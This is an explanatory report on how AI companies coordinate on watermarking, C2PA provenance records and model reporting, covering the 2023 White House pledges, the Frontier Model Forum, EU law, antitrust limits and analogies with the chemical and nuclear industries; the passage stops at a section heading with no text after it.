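# How AI Companies Coordinate on Watermarking and Model Reporting

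## What AI companies coordinate on, and what it takes to verify it

Companies that build generative AI compete for customers, staff and chips, but they have agreed on some shared practices. Two of these give outsiders information about their products. The first is marking, which means attaching signals to AI-generated images, audio, video and text, or embedding signals in them, so that people and software can recognise the material as AI-generated. Since May 2026, for example, OpenAI's images have carried a hidden signal developed by Google DeepMind, a direct competitor. The second is model reporting, which means publishing or submitting information on a model's capabilities, limits, safety tests and risks.

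Some of these practices began as promises to governments, notably a set of pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023. Others came out of industry bodies, and the European Union has since written parts of them into law. People who rely on a company's claim that it marks its output or tests its models need a way to check it. An ordinary user can check some of these claims in an afternoon, but even a specialist can't check others without the company's cooperation.

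### Ways to mark content

Marks carry provenance, which is information about where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes technical marking, a signal that makes the content's artificial origin detectable, from labelling, a visible notice for the viewer.

People can read a visible label, such as a logo in the corner of a video, without any equipment. But *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), points out that novices can easily remove such labels, and that someone can also forge one and put it on a genuine photograph.

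Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. It can identify the tool that made the content and any later edits, and it carries a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone alters the record. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and records that follow it are called Content Credentials. Metadata holds more detail than any other mark but is very easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ordinary events that can strip or break it. A valid signature shows who vouches for the record but doesn't show that a picture is truthful.

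In engineering, a watermark is a signal hidden in the content (pixels, sound or word choices) that a matching detector can find. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of such watermarks. Because the signal is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. A watermark holds much less information than metadata, often just a number that points to a fuller record elsewhere. Skilled attackers can remove even the most robust watermarks, and Young and colleagues rate watermarks as easier to forge than signed metadata. The company also has to insert the watermark before release, so finding none reveals very little, because the picture may be a photograph or come from a system that doesn't add watermarks.

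Fingerprints and logs leave the content untouched, so there is nothing in the file to strip. The company stores a short code computed from each output, or a record of the output itself, and later compares suspect files with what it has stored. The weakness is false matches, which become more common as the store grows. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) puts the tolerable rate for a service with millions of items at one false match per ten million comparisons or lower. Even at that rate, a search through a million stored images has roughly a one in ten chance of returning a wrong match. The best fingerprints tested in the paper at that rate recognised 75.5% of altered images.

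Companies combine methods because each fails in different ways. OpenAI uses metadata for detail and SynthID for cases where the metadata is gone. Combined methods can still fail. When Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked the same images and tried both a watermark and a fingerprint, at least one of the two worked on only 69% of the copies. They tested openly available methods, so this is weak evidence about SynthID. The methods can also interfere with each other. Embedding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their own entry. The Microsoft team modelled 60 combinations of methods under realistic attacks, and only 20 gave a high-confidence answer, according to The Decoder. Plain text is even harder to verify because it cannot carry metadata and paraphrasing can defeat its watermarks.

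Detectors sometimes report an unmarked item as marked (a false positive) or miss a marked item (a false negative).

Watermark detectors can produce too many false positives to be useful. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the standard detectors of TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, on unmarked images, and each version wrongly flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% of them. If a newsroom checked 1,000 pictures, 100 of them watermarked, at those rates the detector would wrongly flag between 53 and 138 of the other 900, so false positives could outnumber correct detections. The remedy is to check for the specific hidden message that the company embeds, instead of accepting any message the detector can read. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these rules the detector applies.

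### The documents of model reporting

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is released with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on how the model handles harmful requests, how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals) and how it performs on biology and hacking tasks. It also discloses that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards even for use inside the company. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI corrected some of this card's health-test figures 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test.

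A safety framework underlies the card. It is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets several thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, and security measures. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter alone. A developer can also easily rewrite its framework. Anthropic's changelog shows nine versions in under three years.

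Anthropic added another document, the risk report, in February 2026. While a system card covers a single release, the risk report comes out every three to six months and covers all the company's public models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. The company must argue in each report that the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after safeguards.

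Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions. Under its policy, at least 200 employees get the unredacted text, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a minimally redacted one. Outside reviewers also receive a nearly complete copy, but the policy guarantees such a review only when the report covers models above a high threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide something important. The blogger thezvi read the 186 pages of the August 2026 edition and, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", a condition that applies to any reader of the public version.

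### Pledge, code and law

A pledge is a voluntary public promise by a company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that pledges usually carry no penalty for breaking them and that often nobody monitors them. A company can therefore get credit for signing a pledge without changing what it does.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to make their output "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. The maximum fine is 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Young and colleagues. But the Act doesn't specify a technique or set a minimum score for detectors.

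A code of practice fills that gap. In EU AI law, it is a voluntary document that signatories can use to show they meet a legal duty. About 190 organisations had signed the marking code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 50 and convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

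In the code, "will" introduces measures that signatories must carry out and that authorities monitor, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce optional ones. The code uses "will" for adding both signed metadata and a watermark to most images, audio and video, but "may" for fingerprints and logs, so a company can follow the code without keeping logs.

Legal force does not make a practice easier to check. Anyone with a detector can check whether a company has kept a voluntary pledge to watermark images. Signatories of the code, by contrast, test their marking against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The authorities can ask for the documentation, and confidentiality rules protect the trade secrets in it.

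### Three levels of checking

The lowest level of evidence is the company's own statement, such as a blog post, a system card, or an answer to a journalist. This is often all that outsiders have. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House pledges, they used only what the companies had published about themselves. A zero meant that they had found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept a pledge without publishing evidence of it would also have scored zero.

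The next kind of verification is a test that anyone can run using a public product or detector, with no more than an ordinary account. Such a test is especially useful because sceptics can repeat it.

The third level is a review that requires the company to grant access, for example to unreleased models, internal records or staff. Third-party assessments are often of this kind, but not always. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Companies that do grant access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. A regulator's inspection also belongs at this level, but in that case the company has a duty to cooperate.

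Access varies greatly within the third level. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the first step. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think nobody can do this yet. A modest public test that outsiders can repeat may therefore be better evidence than a review with special access, if the company chose the review's questions and could veto its results.

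### Two claims compared

To test a company's claim that its images carry a watermark, an outsider needs the company's image generator and a detector that reads the mark. Since May 2026, OpenAI has offered a public tool that checks uploaded images for both Content Credentials and SynthID. The tester generates some pictures, takes screenshots of them to remove the metadata, and uploads the screenshots along with some unedited photographs. If the tool finds the watermark in the screenshots and in none of the photographs, the claim has passed a test that the company did not supervise. The detector still belongs to the company, but the tester knows which files should contain the watermark and would notice if the results were random.

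The claim that a model gives no serious help in making a biological weapon is much harder to check. Someone has to define "serious", and so far the companies write their own definitions. Someone also has to measure the help against what people could do without the model. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

When the public product refuses a request, evaluators learn that the safeguards stopped that request, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. They therefore want to test a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, with the surrounding filters off. Only the company can supply that. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra along with other versions of the model.

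The results were mixed. A pre-release version scored 57.8% on VCT, a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. On another biology test, it scored 61.6%, below its predecessor's 67.6%. The helpful-only version also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the method would work in practice. These findings come from OpenAI's summary in its system card, so anyone who reads only the card is relying on the company's account of an outside review.

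The watermark claim is easier to verify because anyone can create a file and check it at no risk. The weapons claim covers every request a determined person might think of, and judging the answers takes rare expertise. Publishing the full test so that others could repeat it might spread dangerous knowledge.

Even the easy claim becomes harder to verify when it covers everything a company makes. A mark on one file shows only that the company marked that file. If a tester draws ten images at random from one product and all ten are marked, up to about a quarter of that product's images could still be unmarked, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 images, all marked, to bring that upper limit below 1%, and the result holds only for the product and period sampled. OpenAI's watermark started with images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and reached "supported" audio in July 2026,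 so a tester would have to repeat the exercise for each product and format. Confirming that no unmarked image gets out by any route would require examining the company's own production systems, which is a third-level review.

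## The White House pledges and the Frontier Model Forum, 2023

The companies gave the US government their first joint promises on marking and reporting. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July, those four companies, plus Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, announced eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

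### What the companies promised

Most of *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House's July 2023 text, concerns other matters. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release (red-teaming), to share information on risks, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also agreed to reward people who report flaws, to study harms such as bias, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

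In the fifth commitment, companies agreed to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for AI-generated audio and visual content. Because of the "and/or", signed metadata alone would satisfy the commitment, although a screenshot removes it. The commitment excludes plain text, content that people can easily tell from reality, and content that a company makes recognisable as its AI's output, such as an assistant's default voice. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The commitment applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

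The companies also promised tools to determine whether content came from their own systems. Outsiders need such tools to check content, but the pledge doesn't require companies to make them available to the public. If each company builds a detector only for its own output, a journalist with a suspicious picture has to try them all. The companies promised only to work with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate" on a shared method. The White House's September summary made the pledge sound broader than it was, describing mechanisms "to ensure that users know when content is AI-generated" without mentioning that text was excluded.

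Under the sixth commitment, companies publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, limitations that affect the model's suitable uses, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing used to judge fitness for release. Companies may leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish, and they decide which those are. The text sets no format or publication date, and it does not cover models used only internally. As Wang and colleagues point out, this is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to make information public. It is still the easier of the two commitments to check, at least on the surface, because anyone can see whether a report exists, though not what the company left out of it.

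### Which models counted

A scope clause narrowed both commitments. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The clause therefore excluded every model available to the public on the day of signing. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also interprets the pledges as applying only to the next generation of models.

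*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research centre GovAI, calls this explicit focus on frontier models notable. That focus makes sense for reports on dangerous capabilities, because new dangers tend to appear first in the strongest models. It makes much less sense for watermarks, because a forger needs only one convincing picture and an older image generator may be good enough to make it.

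The clause is also vague. It gives no way to measure "overall more powerful" and names no audio model for comparison. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every serious later release. If it means the time of each release, the clause covers only a model more powerful than all its rivals, and would never require a watermark or a report from a company that always came second.

The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compared new models with the signatory's own most advanced model instead of the industry frontier. Few people expected new signatories such as Salesforce and IBM to overtake GPT-4, so the July wording would have required almost nothing of them. The new wording covers a company's next flagship model even if it trails the industry. Nothing in the September text extends this scope to the first seven companies. The wording of the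 fifth and sixth commitments did not change. A few other edits gave signatories more flexibility, for example by making red-teaming subject to privacy law and contractual obligations.

Neither version assigns anyone to check compliance or sets a penalty for noncompliance. Wang and colleagues call the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. They suggest that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they made any changes they would not have made anyway. The pledges outlasted the Biden administration, which obtained them. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments, which the companies intended to keep until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". Later scores for how well the companies kept them varied widely.

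### The Frontier Model Forum

In the second commitment, companies had promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days after the announcement, the four companies from the May meeting founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their launch statement (Anthropic, 2023) describes it as an industry body that would identify best practices, support safety research and share information with governments and others. To join, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and contribute to joint work. The founders defined frontier models as ones exceeding "the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, taken literally, excluded every model already on sale.

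The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria are now more practical. According to its *Annual Report* for 2024–2025, a member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a documented safety record, and clearly intend to contribute. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's announcements. The Forum's *Membership* page lists them among six members, which are all the companies that signed the White House pledges in July 2023 except Inflection.

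Each member company has one employee on the six-person board, and most of the six come from policy or government affairs. The founders had promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, but the annual report lists only the six directors. The Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That pays for a small staff and a series of technical papers, but would hardly cover regular inspections of six of the world's largest AI developers.

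A separate $12 million AI Safety Fund pays for research. The four founding companies paid into it along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant helped SecureBio develop VCT, a virology test it later used to score GPT-6 Astra, so the developers helped pay for a test that outsiders now run on their models.

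The Forum's four workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks, and none covers marking AI-generated content. The Forum is therefore a body for coordinating on model reporting, which it took up in earnest in 2024.

The Partnership on AI had already addressed marking in February 2023, when it published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework. Large technology companies founded the non-profit in 2016, and its members also include civil society groups, universities and media organisations. The framework's ten launch supporters included OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS. The framework has separate recommendations for companies that build generators, people who create content with them, and platforms and publishers that distribute it. It calls visible labels direct disclosure, and watermarks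 and signed metadata indirect disclosure.

Including distributors was an advantage over the White House pledges, which made developers responsible for marking content. Viewers learn nothing from even a perfect watermark if no platform checks for it. The Partnership could not penalise anyone either, but it asked supporters to publish case studies of how they applied the framework. These are companies' own accounts, but they give outsiders something specific to question.

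### Why rivals coordinate, and why it is hard

Competing developers have good reasons to want a common practice. If a fake video from one company's generator disrupts an election, voters and lawmakers may blame the whole industry. A shared detector is also far more useful than a dozen separate ones. A company that expects a law may want lawmakers to base it on a practice the company already follows.

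The trouble is that marking can cost a company customers. Some users don't want their pictures to carry a machine-readable sign of AI origin, and not all of them are dishonest. Suppose that two firms each earn 10 and must each decide whether to watermark. Watermarking costs a firm 1. Each firm that does it also raises public trust in AI products, which is worth 2 to both firms. If only one firm watermarks, users worth 3 move from that firm to the other. The numbers are invented, but they produce these earnings, with Firm A's first:

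| | Firm B watermarks | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A watermarks** | 13, 13 | 8, 15 |
| **Firm A does not** | 15, 8 | 10, 10 |

Both firms earn 13 if they both watermark and 10 if neither does. But whatever B does, A earns 2 more by not watermarking. It gets 15 instead of 13 if B watermarks, and 10 instead of 8 if B doesn't. B has the same incentive, so neither watermarks and both earn 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge doesn't change the payoffs in the table if breaking it has no consequences.

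Cooperation fails here because some users would leave a firm that watermarked alone. If none left, that firm would earn 11 and its rival 12, and each firm would do better to watermark whatever the other did. With these numbers, firms watermark voluntarily as long as the users they would lose are worth less than 1. The loss may well be that small among ordinary customers, who never notice an invisible watermark.

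With users worth 3 at stake, a penalty for not watermarking would have to exceed 2 to change a firm's decision if every violation is detected. The penalty must exceed 4 if outsiders detect half of the violations, and 20, twice what the firm originally earned, if they detect one in ten. Omitted test results are harder to detect than missing watermarks, so a reporting promise needs closer inspection or a much heavier penalty.

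Firms also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. If A stops watermarking and B responds by stopping too, A gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round. Cooperation can last if the firms value each round's earnings at 40% or more of the previous round's, but B has to notice that A has stopped. Retaliation also does nothing about a third firm that never signed, or about users who download an open model and delete the step that adds the watermark.

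### What competition law allows

The firms could try to escape the dilemma with a binding agreement, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Technical standards usually get this more lenient treatment, so developers can generally agree on a file format for provenance records, publish common test methods or pool information about attacks, especially if any company can take part and nobody has to adopt the result.

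The legal risk rises when companies agree on what they will sell or when they will sell it. Companies would have to justify a joint promise never to offer unmarked images, because it takes away something that certain customers want. An agreement to mark no better than a set minimum would be much harder to defend. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar arrangement. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

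A standard can also shut competitors out. For example, the owner of a watermark that everyone must use could charge rivals a ruinous licence fee. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit.

Good intentions do not fully protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case to argue that agencies should not treat other kinds of benefits as making up for lost competition. This could matter for watermarks, because many of the people they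 protect never bought the product. Another expert warned that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI companies but saw value in guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

By 2026 the companies were in a dispute over slowing down AI development together, which is much riskier than coordinating on watermarking. AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's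 Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the exemption bid "moat-digging", which suggests that it saw an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the antitrust debate implies. He is probably right about watermarking and model reporting, because companies can share a watermark format or a system card template without agreeing on prices, output or release dates.

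### The arguments in 2023

The White House secured the pledges quickly, but the fifth commitment set no deadline, so the companies could take as long as they liked to mark anything. Less than three months passed between the May meeting and the announcement, and Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) praised the White House for "moving quickly". By comparison, the EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the marking duty took effect more than five years later.

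The stronger argument was that developers have expertise regulators lack. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer and author of a book on lobbying, said in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) that developers know how their algorithms were built and what data went into them, and that "Regulators will always be behind." In 2023, governments had no established way to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they needed developers' help to write sensible rules. But Fagan also said that companies lobby for their shareholders, and that lawmakers have to avoid lax rules that the industry virtually co-wrote.

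The White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action" and said in its July text that managing AI's risks would require new laws and enforcement. This was a good answer to complaints that the commitments were unenforceable, as VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* noted. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the pledges "an important first step" in the same article, but there was a danger that lawmakers would treat them as sufficient.

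Three years later, the 2023 pledges had still not led to a comparable federal law. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The external auditor is an improvement on the 2023 pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the signatories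 agreed to hire theirs by 31 December 2026.

Europe passed a law requiring AI-generated content to be marked, but it proposed that law two years before the White House pledges, so the pledges deserve little of the credit.

### Two earlier industries

Other industries tried self-regulation long before AI companies did. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. By the end of the decade, the industry's main US trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members adopted codes on pollution, safety and community relations. For years they reported their own progress, without compulsory outside verification or explicit penalties for falling behind.

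King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for size and type of business. Members tended to be dirtier at the start and then improved more slowly than non-members. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison cannot prove that the programme slowed improvement, but it does suggest that poor performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

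Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to correct for the differences between companies that joined the programme and those that did not. They found that it raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. In a companion paper, however, they found that it cut accidents by roughly two thirds. One plausible explanation is that the codes worked where members already had a selfish reason to follow them. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from slow emissions.

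The US nuclear industry set up a stricter system. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator of a commercial reactor joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other utilities. It rates the plant on the team's findings and shows chief executives how their plants compare with others. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

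The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor, backs up INPO's peer pressure. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board to change its leadership, and senior executives left. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had acted.

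According to INPO, a typical US plant went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none by 2010. This evidence is weaker than the chemical studies because there were no non-members for comparison and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period. Still, INPO's inspectors went into the plants and their findings had consequences, while the chemical association mostly relied on what members reported about themselves. Nuclear operators also believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry.

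Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI companies lack. Most US utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one. AI developers share a reputation, as the nuclear operators did, but their users can change products in minutes.

The 2023 pledges were much more like early Responsible Care than INPO, as the companies reported on themselves and faced no penalty. The Forum at least asks for a safety record before it admits a member, which should keep out some companies that only want the reputation that comes with membership. INPO's example also suggests that accountability may not have to be public. It keeps its plant ratings confidential, which encourages operators to be frank, and the public relies on a regulator with its own inspectors and the power to act. No US agency had a comparable role for AI models in 2023.

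Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since sought a stronger arrangement and are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies based the plan on FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokerage firms. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The three companies also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They are now going ahead without it and have not said what the new body could do to a member that breaks its rules.

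## The C2PA standard for signed provenance records, 2021 to 2025

The White House pledges left companies to agree on a common way of marking content with the help of standards bodies. One such body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), already existed for signed metadata. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic had founded it in February 2021, according to C2PA's founding announcement (2021).

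C2PA's founders were worried about disinformation and content fraud of every kind, and they published version 1.0 of the standard in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. That is why the standard can describe the history of almost any file, from a press photograph to a PDF, and why much of it has nothing to do with AI. C2PA software only reads what someone chose to record and doesn't examine a picture for signs of AI generation.

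### The AI developers join

Microsoft was a founder, but the other large AI developers joined three years later. C2PA (2024) announced on 8 February 2024 that Google had joined its steering committee, and on 7 May that OpenAI had. Meta followed on 5 September, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024), and C2PA added Amazon a week later. By then, five of the seven companies that had signed the White House pledges in July 2023 were on the committee. The other two, Anthropic and Inflection, were best known for chatbots, and plain text can't carry C2PA metadata.

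Only steering committee members can approve the final text of the standard, and a seat costs $27,000, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum (Kaye and Dixon, 2025). C2PA (2025) counted 11 steering committee members and more than 300 members in all. The fee is trivial for a company like Google, so a seat is weak evidence of how seriously a member will use the standard.

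Social media companies were slower to commit. Twitter joined C2PA in May 2021 but left after Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X. TikTok was an ordinary member until it took a committee seat in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026).

### The Munich election accord

Eight days after Google joined, many of the same companies signed a separate, voluntary accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Twenty companies signed it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists AI developers such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. It also lists platforms where a fake would spread, including Meta, TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and X. It does not list Midjourney, which ran one of the most popular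 image generators.

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) applied to convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that faked candidates or election officials, or misled people about how to vote. Signatories said they would work towards attaching machine-readable provenance to realistic AI output, look for deceptive content on their platforms, share what they learned with each other, and tell the public what they were doing.

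These promises were soft. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) quotes the companies' pledge to take "reasonable precautions", but they did not commit to removing deepfakes, and the accord did not name anyone to check on them. In *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start*, the Brussels think tank Bruegel called the accord a good start, but only a start. The number of signatories later grew to 27, according to the Munich Security Conference.

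Each company decided what to report afterwards. In December 2024, Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during that year's major elections. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the leading US politicians in the month before the presidential vote. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Meta's excludes any fake that fact-checkers never saw or didn't recognise. Even if AI fakes were rare in 2024, the accord may not be the reason, because campaigns can mislead voters without AI by putting a false caption on old footage.

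### How one image gets its record

Suppose someone asks OpenAI's image generator for a picture of a flooded shopping street. Before sending the file, OpenAI's software embeds a record in it, which C2PA calls a manifest.

The record starts with assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA's 2025 paper describes 20 standard types, two of them compulsory. The first covers actions. Here the action is "created", and a standard code identifies the source as generative AI. The second uses a hash to tie the record to this image.

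A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. C2PA commonly uses SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When the software computes an image's hash, it skips the part of the file that holds the record, because a record can't contain a hash of itself.

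Next, the software lists the assertions in a summary called the claim, along with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with a private key that OpenAI keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the claim hasn't changed. Because the claim contains hashes of the assertions, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the image, a single signature protects the whole file.

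A public key is just a long number, though, so a forger could generate a pair of keys and claim they were OpenAI's. The record therefore includes a certificate from a certificate authority vouching that the key belongs to a particular company or product. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to confirm that a shopping site is genuine. Forgers could also set up their own certificate authority, so C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

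Certificates expire, often long before people stop looking at the picture. The software can therefore get a time stamp from a trusted outside service to show that the record existed while the certificate was valid. A camera with no internet connection can sign first and add the time stamp later, if the certificate hasn't expired.

When a viewer opens the picture in software that supports C2PA, the software repeats the calculations. It hashes the image and the assertions and compares the results with the record, then checks the signature and traces the certificate to the trust list. Different kinds of tampering fail at different points:

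| What a forger does | What the viewer's software finds |
|---|---|
| Changes part of the image | The image doesn't match its hash |
| Changes the image and rewrites the record to match | The signature doesn't match the claim |
| Signs the rewritten record with a new key | The signature is valid, but no authority on the trust list vouches for the key |
| Deletes the record | Nothing to check |

A program that supports C2PA can edit an image without breaking its provenance record. If a designer crops a photo, for example, the program writes a new record that lists the original as an "ingredient" and attaches the original's record. A program without C2PA support changes the image but leaves the old hash, which no longer matches, so the check fails even when the edit was honest.

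The standard partly addresses the problem of deleted records. A company can store a copy of the record online and use a watermark or fingerprint to find it again, although C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches.

### What a valid signature proves

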